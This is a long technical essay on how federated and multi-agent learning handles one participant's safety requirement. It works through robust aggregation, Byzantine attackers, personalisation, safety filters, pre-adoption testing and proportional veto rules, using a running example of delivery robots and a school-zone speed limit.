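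Good scores on a survey are much weaker evidence that a safety requirement would survive. One sample question is whether Germany has too much, too little, or about the right amount of influence in the EU. A model that gets a country's views on this slightly wrong does little harm. But a safety limit has a threshold, so a model that comes close to meeting it may still break it.

A model can score well despite such a failure. For questions with ordered options, the score is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and actual answers, with distance measured as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Suppose the options are "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "always", and everyone in a group says that sharing patients' records without consent is "never" acceptable. A model that puts all its probability on "rarely" is off by one step out of three and scores 0.67. If it puts 70%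 on "never" and 30% on "rarely", it scores 0.90, higher than any group average in the table above.

The task is also to forecast opinions, not to act on them. A model could correctly predict that most people in a country oppose sharing medical records and still share them when a user asks. The model must predict which options "a typical group" would be more likely to choose, without being told which group, so the best response is a compromise between the groups' answers.

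A better test would assign each group a list of things the model must never do, give the model tasks where it could do them, and count the violations of each list. Varying a group's weight from a half to a hundredth would show whether violations of its list rise gradually or jump as soon as the group is outnumbered, as errors did in Chakraborty and colleagues' reward model.

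## Do defences against hostile participants silence honest minorities?

Plain averaging offers no protection against a participant that lies. The tenth robot could not submit the speed of −7 that would have brought the mean down to 0.2, but a neural network's parameters can take any value. If a parameter is 1 in the other nine copies, an attacker can move its mean to any target m by submitting 10m − 9. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that a single faulty machine can skew a plain average arbitrarily.

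An undefended mean is also risky for minorities, because an attacker can use this power against them. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) let one client in ten submit parameters that cancelled the others' expected contribution and put its own model in their place. On a census task, the attack lowered accuracy on women's records and widened the accuracy gap by 53 points. When the server replaced the mean with either of two standard defences, the gap changed by less than two points.

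These defences are examples of robust aggregation, which replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme updates can't move far. Three rules are standard:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across all copies.
- The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of attackers the server prepares for.
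- Krum keeps one client's whole update. It adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients, and picks the update with the lowest total.

If the server of the ten robots prepares for one attacker, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1, compared with 0.92 for the plain mean. The median of nine 1s and one 0.2 is 1. The trimmed mean drops the 0.2 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight values average 1. Krum adds up each robot's squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours and picks a robot with the lowest total. Each fast robot scores 0 and the tenth scores 7 × 0.8² = 4.48, so Krum picks a fast robot.

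The tenth robot loses much more than that difference of 0.08, because the remedies in earlier sections only work if its influence is above zero. With averaging after every step, its steep loss brought the fleet down to 0.09. With the median, the fleet goes to 1 however steep that loss is, because the median of the ten gradients is always a fast robot's gradient. The tenth robot cannot move the others by raising its multiplier without limit, or by projecting its copy back to 0.2 after every round. Even if the other nine agents are indifferent to a safety parameter, their zero gradients make the median zero and the parameter never changes, whereas repeated averaging would only have delayed the change.

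### Failures without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that standard defences can fail when every participant is honest. They trained a digit classifier with 20 honest workers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different workers held different digits. One defence, the geometric median, uses the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Another, centred clipping, limits how far each update can pull the result away from a reference point, then averages. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

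| Rule | Workers have similar data | Workers have different digits | Different digits, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models that scored below 90% learned only the two or three most common digits. A model with 80% accuracy may therefore have failed to learn most of the classes.

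Results from real hospital data are more mixed. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four to six hospitals or regions. The smallest hospital in the heart-disease data was Swiss and had 30 training patients. With no attacker present, the median gave it 0.49 times the influence it would have had in an equal-weight mean. Weighting the median by patient numbers reduced its influence to zero. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8% with the weighted median and 63.0% with a weighted mean.

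The unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping tended to discount whichever hospital sent the most distant updates, whatever its size. In the skin-image data, that was often a large centre. The largest held 53% of the images but had less than half of an equal share of influence under the median. The smallest had more than one and a half times an equal share, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median. On the heart data, the worst-served hospital reached 69.8% with the unweighted median, instead of 66.6%. So a defence can help a small participant with typical updates, but a participant with an unusual requirement should expect to be discounted.

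Weighting the median by share of the data also lets a participant with more than half determine the result alone. In the skin-image data, this cut accuracy at the second-largest centre from 74.3% to 43.1%. Malkani's models were all linear, so the figures may differ for full neural networks.

### What mixing restores

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, which averages updates in small random groups and then applies the robust rule to the group averages. A group average is usually closer to the overall mean than a single update is, so the rule is less likely to discard it. With groups of two, bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy in their experiment.

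*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduces nearest-neighbour mixing, which groups updates by similarity. Before the robust rule runs, this method replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The table shows how these methods affect the robots' finished models when the fleet has one or three school robots and the server prepares for one attacker.

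| Rule | Speed with one school robot | Speed with three school robots |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 0.80 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 |
| Bucketing in pairs, then median | 1 | 0.6 in two-thirds of rounds, otherwise 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | 1 | 0.82 |

Neither form of mixing helps the lone robot. Bucketing puts it in one of five pairs, and the other four still have a speed of 1. Nearest-neighbour mixing gives each fast robot the average of nine fast robots. Three school robots regain influence under bucketing, because random pairing often spreads them over three of the five pairs. But if the server prepares for three attackers instead of one, nearest-neighbour mixing returns 1 again, because each fast robot averages only with the other six. A minority no larger than the number of attackers the server expects can lose its influence completely.

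Three attackers would regain influence from bucketing in the same way. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe this drawback as a drop in the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad updates that can make a rule fail. Pairing updates lowers it from a half to a quarter in the worst case, where every bad update lands in a different pair.

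Nearest-neighbour mixing improves on the original rule's guarantee only if the hostile share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ measures that rule's error. This threshold is always less than a ninth. Mixing did better in Allouah and colleagues' experiments. With four attackers among 17 workers whose data differed greatly, it raised the median's accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 19% to 75%, while bucketing reached 43%. Training without attackers gave 98%. However, *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that both methods become much weaker as the share of attackers grows. Nearest-neighbour mixing also compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when there are many clients.

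The standard measure of robustness does not reveal the harm to a lone participant. Allouah and colleagues define κ by

(squared distance between the result and the honest mean) ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

and require this for every set of n − f updates that might be the honest ones. They prove that no rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 for ten robots and one attacker. Now suppose the tenth robot is honest and one of the fast ones is hostile. The honest mean is 0.911 and the variance is 0.0632. A rule that returns 1 has a squared error of 0.0079, exactly an eighth of the variance. It can ignore the tenth robot entirely and still achieve the best possible κ.

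### Networks that discard extreme neighbours

Networks without a server also need a defence, because a stubborn agent can pull all the others to its own value. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) recall their earlier finding that one self-interested agent can make all the others learn policies that serve its goal.

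Under resilient consensus, each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives from its neighbours and averages the rest. Figura and colleagues apply this trimming to the neighbours' estimated errors instead of to every parameter, which leaves attackers less room to manipulate individual parameters. They prove that the cooperative agents' estimates converge to a bounded common value if each cooperative agent has at most H hostile neighbours and the network is (2H + 1)-robust. A network is (2H + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. The star of ten robots does not meet this condition even for H = 1, since each outer robot has only one neighbour.

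If all ten robots are connected and H is 1, each fast robot discards the school robot's value of 0.2. The school robot can stay at 0.2, but it can no longer lower the others' values.

Trimming can also reverse a judgement about rewards. The earlier example had nine rewards of 1 and one of −100 for breaking a rule, with a mean of −9.1. If the agents drop the highest and lowest values, the mean becomes 1, and breaking the rule looks worthwhile. Trimming removes the kind of rare, severe objection that a safety requirement may produce.

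### Clipping and privacy noise

Clipping is gentler because it shortens any update longer than a set length but keeps its direction, so every client retains some influence. Suppose the robots average gradients after every step and the server clips each gradient to a size of at most 1. Only the tenth robot's gradients are clipped, and the fleet settles at a speed of 0.89 instead of 0.09. To keep the speed at 0.2, the server would have to allow gradients of up to 7.2, the same value that the tenth robot's multiplier had to reach. A clipping bound therefore works like a cap on the multiplier, and the tenth robot's operator may not know that the server has set one.

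Centred clipping did well in both Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment and Malkani's. In Malkani's tests without attackers, its average accuracy was within 0.2 points of the unweighted mean's on two datasets and 2.5 points above it on the third. The Swiss hospital still had only 64% of its equal share of influence. Wang and colleagues object that clipping also leaves distant attackers some influence, and that the resulting error grows as honest clients' data become more varied. Their own rule gives no weight to updates beyond a threshold, which works better against attackers but removes the influence that clipping leaves a distant honest client.

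Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise. When it protects whole clients, it guarantees that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one client had not taken part. A strong guarantee therefore limits how much one client's requirement can shape the model, though a requirement shared by many clients can still shape it.

Rance and Svoboda tested a weaker version, using noise intended to stop attacks. On the census task, overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to 75.7% with no attacker present. The accuracy gap between common and uncommon kinds of record grew by about 52 points, compared with 2 for the trimmed mean and 0.5 for Krum. On an image task, the noise did not stop the attack either, and accuracy fell to 17.6%. These results cover only one form of noise on particular tasks, but here it greatly reduced accuracy on the minority's records and provided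 very little protection.

### When an honest update looks hostile

Better filtering cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose the tenth robot sends the gradients of its steep loss. If it is honest, the speed that best balances all ten losses is 0.09. If it is an attacker sending the same numbers, the best speed for the nine honest robots is 1. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so it must choose the same speed. That speed will be at least 0.455 away from the right answer in one of the cases.

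Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. For any training method, there are honest losses for which the expected squared gradient at the final model is at least proportional to

δ · ζ²

where δ is the hostile share and ζ² is the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average. More training does not reduce this error. The bound can be avoided if all honest gradients vanish at the same model, as they may in a very large network. But the proof for that case also requires the honest gradients to stay fairly similar during training, and one concerned agent among nine indifferent ones is far outside the permitted range.

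Rance and Svoboda make the same argument with a simple task. Six clients learned the OR function, which returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1. Only one client had examples of a particular input pair. Krum and the trimmed mean both treated that client as malicious, and accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on all clients' data combined was still 92%. A filter that always accepted this client's updates would let in an attack on another task, where the same updates were malicious because the correct answer for that pair was 0. Rance and Svoboda built the dataset to show that the failure is possible, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens.

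Attackers can exploit the ambiguity by copying an honest participant. In another of Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments, five of 25 workers copied one honest worker, making its data seem more common than they were. Accuracy was 64% with the median and 37% with Krum, compared with 93% with the plain mean. The same ambiguity helps explain why filters did little against the clients with unaligned data in federated instruction tuning. Those clients' updates were the normal result of training on different conversations.

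### What other evidence could help

A server with trusted data can test what an update does instead of how unusual it looks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied this approach for q-FFL, which enlarges the updates of clients with high losses. A filter based on size rejected 22 to 36% of updates from the honest clients with the highest losses. FUSE uses 20 trusted examples of each class to work out how training on that class would change the model, then checks whether an update could be a mixture of those changes. It rejected at most 10% of updates from the same honest clients and caught 86 to 99.8% of hostile ones. But it failed against one attack on a news-classification task, where it caught no hostile updates and rejected 68% of the high-loss honest ones.

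The influence that FUSE preserved for high-loss clients also fell, from 84% to 61%, when the server was set up for four attackers but there were none. Accuracy hardly changed.

Trusted data can even remove the need for an honest majority. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only an honest server and one honest client. But someone has to collect the data, and it must cover the minority's requirement. If the server's test drives never pass the school, the tenth robot's update will seem only to slow deliveries. FUSE's guarantee similarly assumes that honest clients differ in how many examples of each class they have, but that the examples themselves are alike.

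Erbani and colleagues do without trusted data by asking clients to train towards a declared mix of classes. Each client gives more weight to the classes that are rare in its own data, so honest updates become more alike and attackers stand out. This suits clients that have different data but a common goal, so it would not reconcile the school robot, which has a different goal, with the other nine.

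A participant's history is a less reliable guide, because an honest client with a stable requirement should keep pushing the model in the same direction, but some attacks also add a small, consistent bias in every round. Rance and Svoboda found that Krum repeatedly ranked some honest clients below others, so a reputation system could steadily worsen a minority's position. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) looks within each round for updates that are suspiciously alike, which helps against attackers who coordinate, but it still gives no weight to the f clients with the lowest scores, whether or not f attackers are present.

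The most direct evidence a server can use is a checkable statement of the limit, such as "speed at most 0.2" or a list of requests that the model must refuse. The server can then test for the limit without guessing why an update is unusual. It should test the shared model, because judging each update separately can exclude the clients the test is meant to protect. Rance and Svoboda tried a defence that rejected updates that made accuracy less even across groups. On an image task, it held the accuracy gap to 0.34 points under attack. But in a second constructed task, it rejected an honest client whose rare data at first made accuracy less even but would have improved the final model. That client's accuracy fell from 100% to 75%.

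A server that has the limit can also enforce it with its own multiplier after the robust rule combines the updates. The requirement then no longer depends on whether the tenth robot's update passes a filter. However, the operator has to disclose the limit, and the server has to test every new version of the model. Testing a speed setting only requires reading one number, but testing a language model's refusals requires trying a sample of harmful requests, and the model may still comply with a request outside that sample.

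## Does a separate model for each participant solve the problem?

If the tenth robot can't change the shared model, it could use a different one. Under personalisation, each client ends up with a model that is partly shared and partly its own. The tenth robot could use what the whole fleet has learned about finding doors and avoiding kerbs, and still drive at 0.2 past the school. This can work well for a requirement about the tenth robot's own driving, as long as that robot has enough data, but it doesn't change how the other nine drive.

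### Four ways to personalise

The simplest way to give each client its own model is local fine-tuning, in which the client trains the finished federated model further on its own data. The server doesn't have to change anything, and no later averaging undoes the client's training.

A second way is to keep some layers of the network private. The early layers turn the input into features, and the last layer, or head, turns those features into an answer. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes FedRep as a method in which clients share the early layers and each trains its own head. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) lists FedPer, FedBABU and LG-FedAvg as other methods that split the model into shared and private parts. For the robots, the shared layers might recognise a school, and the tenth robot's private head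 might then choose 0.2.

But the server still averages the shared layers. *AutoFed* (2025), which applies a split of this kind to traffic forecasting, points out that a client with very unusual data affects the shared part only in proportion to its weight in the average. The paper presents this as a safeguard against outliers, but it also means that the shared layers may be slow to learn to recognise schools if only the tenth robot needs them to.

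Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, let each client train a complete second model. The clients train a shared model w* as usual, and client k also trains a personal model v_k to

minimise F_k(v_k) + (λ/2) · ‖v_k − w*‖²

where F_k is the client's own loss and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the shared model. At λ = 0 the client trains alone, and as λ grows its model approaches the shared one. The personal models never enter the average.

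Suppose that all ten robots have losses with a curvature of 1, so the shared speed is 0.9. The tenth robot's personal speed is then 0.9λ/(1 + λ), and each of the others has a personal speed of (1 + 0.9λ)/(1 + λ). (The robot figures in this section are again calculated illustrations.)

| λ | Tenth robot's speed | Speed of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
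| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The tenth robot keeps to 0.2 only if λ is below about 0.29. In experiments without strong attacks, Li and colleagues had clients choose a λ of 0.1, 1 or 2 by testing on held-out data, and set it to 1 for clients with fewer than four held-out examples. With a λ of 1, the tenth robot would drive at more than twice its limit. A steeper loss would help. With a curvature of 91 and the same shared speed, a λ of 1 would give a speed of 0.01. The operator of a robot with a hard limit can also move the personal model back to 0.2 after training, and it will stay there.

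Clustering gives each group of similar clients its own model. Sattler and colleagues first train one shared model until it stops improving. If some clients' gradients are still large, no single model suits everyone, and the server compares the directions of the clients' updates. It then splits the clients into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the highest similarity between any two clients in different groups, and repeats the process within each group. The tenth robot's gradient points in the opposite direction to the other nine's, so the first split puts it in a group of its own.

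### How much clients gain

Personalisation usually improves accuracy on clients' own data. The table gives average accuracy in the original tests of Ditto, on handwritten characters and on photographs of celebrities.

| Method | Characters (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 62.8 | 69.2 |
| Shared model | 80.4 | 91.1 |
| Shared model, then fine-tuning | 81.5 | 91.2 |
| Ditto | 83.6 | 91.4 |

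Most of the gain over each client training alone came from the shared model, and personalisation added at most three points. It hardly narrowed the differences between clients. On the photographs, the standard deviation across clients was 19 points with the shared model and 18 with Ditto, so some clients still had a model that worked poorly for them.

Ditto helped clients much more when their shared model was under attack. On pictures of clothing, the shared model's accuracy fell to 55.1% when a fifth of the clients sent enlarged hostile updates. The honest clients' personal models still averaged 90.2%, above the 87.4% those clients reached by training alone.

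The gains are larger when clients want different answers to the same question. Sattler and colleagues divided 20 clients into four groups that each labelled the same kinds of pictures differently. One shared model was right about 20% of the time, and clustering raised this to nearly 60%. In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, Brännvall (2026) tested clients that differed in both their labels and their pictures. FedAvg scored 74.3% and Ditto 88.0%, while a separate model for each true group scored 91.4%.

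Recent comparisons don't agree on a best method. On image recognition, *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* reports that its own version of fine-tuning beat FedPer, FedRep and Ditto in every setting. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) had four clients, some with one type of engine fault and some with a mixture. On the simpler data, private heads came within about 0.5 of central training's error, while FedAvg was about 2 behind. On the harder data, private heads came within about 2, while FedAvg was about 6 behind. A method that combined private heads with clustering did equally well, but it put all four clients in a single cluster in every run because the private heads had already accounted for the differences that might have separated the clients.

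These are all measures of accuracy. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, instead measured group fairness within each client's own data. Their clients were the US states and Puerto Rico, and one task was to predict whether a person has a job. All five personalised methods were more accurate than FedAvg and fairer between men and women, who were about equally common in the data, although none aimed at fairness.

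The results for race were mixed. Non-White people with jobs made up only about a tenth of the records in most states. Clustering was slightly less fair than FedAvg because each cluster's model was trained on fewer of these records. Fine-tuning a model that had been trained on everyone's records was fairer than FedAvg.

Yang and colleagues also let clients choose a cluster partly by fairness. Each client joins the cluster whose model gives the lowest value of

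γ · (loss on the client's data) + (1 − γ) · (fairness gap on the client's data)

where γ is between 0 and 1. On the employment task, this narrowed one racial gap, the difference in how often the model correctly identifies people who have jobs, from 7.8 to 7.0 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.5%.

The same idea might help a lone client with a safety limit, if the second term measured how far each cluster's model breaks that limit. In a simulation with eight clients, two with unusual data formed their own group when clustered by accuracy but joined four others when clustered by fairness. A school robot might likewise be grouped with hospital robots that drive slowly for other reasons, even if their routes have little in common, but there would be no such group in a fleet where every other robot drives at 1.

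### Too little data for a model of one's own

A separate model has less data to learn from, and this hurts small clients most. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025) found that clusters of one or very few clients perform poorly because their data are often insufficient. Sattler and colleagues' method would put the tenth robot in such a cluster.

Small datasets also make it harder to find the right cluster. In Sattler and colleagues' tests, 20 examples per client were enough to separate clients by how their digits were labelled, but a harder image dataset required about 500. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025), which groups clients using a measure of the mix of classes in their data, warns that the measure is unreliable for extremely small datasets.

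In Brännvall's tests, every existing method lost between 6% and 85% of its accuracy when clients had about 200 examples instead of about 6,000. Brännvall proposes a single model that takes 32 numbers describing the client's data as an extra input, so that it can behave differently for each client. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant as the data shrank. But Brännvall trained this model centrally on pooled data, so the result doesn't show that the model would stay accurate if it were trained by averaging clients' models.

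*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (Naseer, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result for small clients. Ten clients classified news stories, tweets or sentences from medical abstracts, and the smallest client had about 20 examples. The worst-served client did far better under FedAvg than when every client trained alone. Ditto recovered only 4 to 12% of that difference, even at the best λ between 0.1 and 10.

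That score favours a shared model, because it penalises a client's model for mistakes on kinds of text that the client doesn't have. Results on clients' own test data were erratic, and Ditto recovered between −22% and 23% of the difference. The smallest client also had no real conflict with the others, since its updates were almost at right angles to the group's average (a cosine similarity of about 0.01). So Naseer and colleagues' advice to keep a data-poor client on the shared model makes sense for a client that only lacks data. But the school robot's updates point directly against the majority's, so the shared model could be unsafe for it even if it has little data.

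Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on data other than the client's own. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven datasets in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. As clients fine-tuned for longer, accuracy on their own data rose or held steady, but accuracy on other clients' data fell. Taking smaller steps, changing fewer weights and penalizing movement away from the shared model all failed to prevent this. Training only the last layer and then the whole network reduced this drop in accuracy.

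This matters for safety because a client's own records may not include the dangers it will meet later. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose future patients differ from its past ones. A robot fine-tuned on a summer of school deliveries could lose what it had learned about icy roads from the rest of the fleet.

Someone also has to store, update and test all these models. A safety test of the shared model is weak evidence of how safe its fine-tuned versions are, so a fleet with ten personal models needs ten tests, repeated after every update.

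### The other nine still pass the school

Suppose the tenth operator requires that no robot speed past the school. In the Ditto table above, lowering λ slows the tenth robot but lets the other nine drive faster. If all ten pass the school equally often, their average speed there stays at 0.9 for every value of λ.

The effect is worse if the shared model was already safe. When the tenth robot's loss had a curvature of 91 and the robots averaged after every step, the whole fleet drove at 0.09. If each robot trains its own model, the other nine return to 1. With Ditto and a λ of 1, they drive at about 0.55, and λ would have to be at least 7.3 to keep them at or below 0.2. Personalisation removes the tenth operator's influence because that operator's strong objection restrained the others only while they all had to use the same model.

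A personal model can meet a participant's safety requirement if the requirement applies only to that participant's own copy. For example, a cancer centre can have its own model flag more borderline scans for a second opinion. A personal model is not enough for a participant that wants every copy of a language model to withhold instructions for making a nerve agent, because someone looking for the instructions can use whichever copy has the weakest safeguards.

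Separate models also don't protect anyone who uses the unmodified shared model, such as a robot that joins the fleet later. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of recognising people's physical activities, local fine-tuning improved clients' accuracy on their own data, but the shared model still scored 0.08 below a centrally trained model on a common test.

### A filter outside the model

Another option is to leave the averaged model alone and check its actions. In the school zone, a few lines of code on the tenth robot could replace any speed above 0.2 with 0.2. Averaging can't weaken this rule because the rule isn't in the parameters.

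Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, describe the general form, called a safety filter. It takes the action that a model proposes and makes the smallest change that satisfies

B(next state) ≤ B(current state) − α(B(current state))

Here B is a barrier function, which is zero or negative in the states the filter treats as safe, and α controls how quickly the robot may approach the edge of that region.

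For example, let B be 2 minus the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres, and let α halve its input. At a distance of 6 metres, B is −4. After the next step, B must be at most −2, so the robot must be at least 4 metres away. If the model proposes an action that would bring the robot to 3 metres, the filter substitutes one that brings it to 4. The next step may bring the robot to 3 metres and the one after that to 2.5, but it never comes closer than 2.

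If the robot starts in the safe region and the conditions of the theorem hold, it stays there whatever the model proposes. None of the training methods in earlier sections gives such a strong guarantee. But the filter must predict the next state correctly, and a pedestrian who suddenly steps forward can make the prediction wrong. There must also always be an action the filter can permit. If the robot's brakes can't keep it 4 metres away in the example above, no action satisfies the condition, so B is not a valid barrier function for that robot.

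Zhang and colleagues note that a filter which checks only the next step can also leave robots in deadlock, with each one safe but unable to move on. Their method therefore trains the policy to satisfy the barrier condition, without needing a formula for how the world responds. In simulation, it was safe in nearly 100% of cases. But the method puts the safety behaviour back into trained parameters, where later averaging could damage it.

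With several agents, the guarantee assumes that all of them follow the safe policy. Suppose the tenth robot is 6 metres from another robot and the two must stay at least 2 metres apart. If only the tenth robot has a filter, it can stop completely and the other can still drive 5 metres towards it in one step, leaving them 1 metre apart. The same filter on all ten robots would protect the school, but the other nine operators would have to install it.

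For a language model, the equivalent is a separate program that checks each answer before the user receives it. Nobody can measure harm in text as clearly as a distance in metres, so the program can make mistakes too.

### A test before adoption

An agent can also test the behaviour of each new averaged model and keep the last accepted one if the new model fails. Like the server's test in the previous section, this test can cover only a sample of cases.

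If a model passes all n cases in a random sample, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small clients are again at a disadvantage. Naseer and colleagues set aside a tenth of each client's data for testing, which left the smallest client with about two examples. The table is also reliable only if the test cases resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A client that draws test cases from its own records can miss the same rare dangers that fine-tuning misses.

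Testing many models makes a lucky pass more likely. A model that fails in 5% of cases has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random cases. But if the server sends out 100 such models over 100 rounds, and the client tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. The client can reduce this risk by testing less often or by using more cases each time.

A model can also pass a test without doing anything useful. Naseer and colleagues point out that if a client's test data contain only one class, a model that always names that class gets a perfect score. This happened in one of Brännvall's tests, where each client had only one kind of picture and models trained alone scored 100%. A robot that never moves would likewise pass any test of maximum speed, so the test has to cover deliveries as well as speed. If the agent fine-tunes the averaged model, it should test the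 model again, because fine-tuning can make it violate a requirement it met before.

A test can reject an unsafe model, but it doesn't supply a safe replacement. If the server keeps sending the tenth robot a model that drives at 0.92, the robot will reject it every time and learn nothing more from the fleet. The other nine can still adopt the rejected model and use it to drive past the school. The tenth operator's test would prevent that only if one failed test blocked the release for every robot.

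## Should one participant have a veto, and can it be abused?

If the server blocks every averaged model that fails the tenth operator's test, that operator has a veto over the whole fleet. The veto protects people whose safety depends on the other nine robots, but it also lets one participant block a model for everyone, and an operator who wants more than safety requires would be tempted to abuse it.

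### What a veto costs and what it protects

A weighted mean favors the group's total benefit. If a requirement in a group of ten harms the other nine participants more than it helps the one who wants it, there is a good case for overriding it. Some requirements are also mistakes. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of demanding a limit that is far too strict. If the fleet always obeys the strictest limit, a fleet of ten has a 40% chance of obeying a mistake, and a fleet of 100 has a 99% chance. With a mean, each mistaken limit gets only its operator's small share of the weight.

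*Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much one dissenter can worsen the others' results. All agents but one have the same preferences, and the last has the opposite preferences. With ten agents, a rule that puts the worst-off agent first gives every agent about a tenth of its best possible result. Without the dissenter, the same rule would give the other nine their best possible result.

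The case for protecting a safety limit is that it differs from an ordinary preference. In a sum of losses, enough small savings of time outweigh an injury, which is why the best shared speed rose above 0.2 when the fleet grew to 24 robots. The schoolchildren have no copy of the model and no loss term in the sum, so the tenth operator is the only participant who represents them. The arithmetic of mistakes also applies to knowledge. If each operator has a 5% chance of knowing about a danger that nobody else has met, a fleet of 100 operators almost certainly includes one who does, and a plain mean gives that operator 1% of the weight.

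*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adds that a count of approvals can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from a united minority's strong objection. The paper tests voting rules on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions. People had ranked the answers in each set and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 sets, accepting every answer with majority approval meant accepting at least one answer that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of blocking power.

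### A veto in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed that proportional share as a compromise called the proportional veto core. A group that makes up a tenth of the participants can block a tenth of the options. More exactly, a group with a share s of the participants can block an option if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the options to it. Moulin showed that any rule that guarantees groups more blocking power than this will sometimes leave no options.

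This gives the school very little in the robot example. If the tenth operator always prefers a slower speed and the other nine always prefer a faster one, the tenth can block speeds above 0.9 and the nine can block speeds below 0.9, which leaves only 0.9. A group would need 80% of the participants to block everything above 0.2.

Chaudhury and colleagues prove that, under very mild conditions that ordinary neural networks meet, there is a model that no group can block, up to a small tolerance. But for a single agent among ten, this guarantees little more than that the agent would not rank the model in the worst tenth.

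Dong and colleagues adapt the proportional veto to consent. Participants say which options they find acceptable and can help block only the others. In the version they favour, s participants out of n can block a share s/(n − s) of the options if everyone else approves of those options. One robot in ten could block a ninth of the speeds, and five could block all of them. This version never accepted an answer that most people rejected, while the plain proportional veto did in 52 of the 319 sets.

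The power of a proportional veto depends on the list of options. If developers offer 20 candidate models, one of ten participants can block only the model it ranks last. That protects the participant only if the other 19 are safe. Whoever draws up the list can therefore weaken the veto without changing the rule.

### Limits that no shared model can meet

With full vetoes, two participants can together rule out every model. Suppose the ninth robot carries blood to a hospital and must drive at 0.6 or faster, while the school robot still needs 0.2 or slower. The other eight accept any speed.

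If every robot projects its copy back inside its own limit after each average, the eight settle at 0.4, the hospital robot stays at 0.6 and the school robot at 0.2. The average is 0.4, which breaks both limits. Private multipliers also lead to 0.4 if the robots average after every small step and the eight would gain from speed. But both multipliers keep rising because neither limit is met, so a multiplier that never levels off is a warning that the limits may be incompatible. If only one of the two multipliers is capped, the fleet ends at the limit of the operator whose multiplier is uncapped, so the outcome depends on a technical setting.

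It is better to choose a rule for relaxing the limits openly. One principled rule minimises the largest violation:

minimise t, subject to g_i(θ) ≤ s_i · t for every agent i

Here g_i(θ) is the amount by which the model breaks agent i's limit, and s_i is the size of violation that counts as one unit for that limit. With equal scales, the fleet drives at 0.4 and breaks each limit by 0.2. Adding a second school robot would not change this result, but it would lower the average under projection to 0.33. The speed depends heavily on the scales, and falls to 0.3 if breaking the school's limit counts as three times as serious. Somebody therefore has to set the scales by deciding how serious a late delivery of blood is compared with a fast robot near children.

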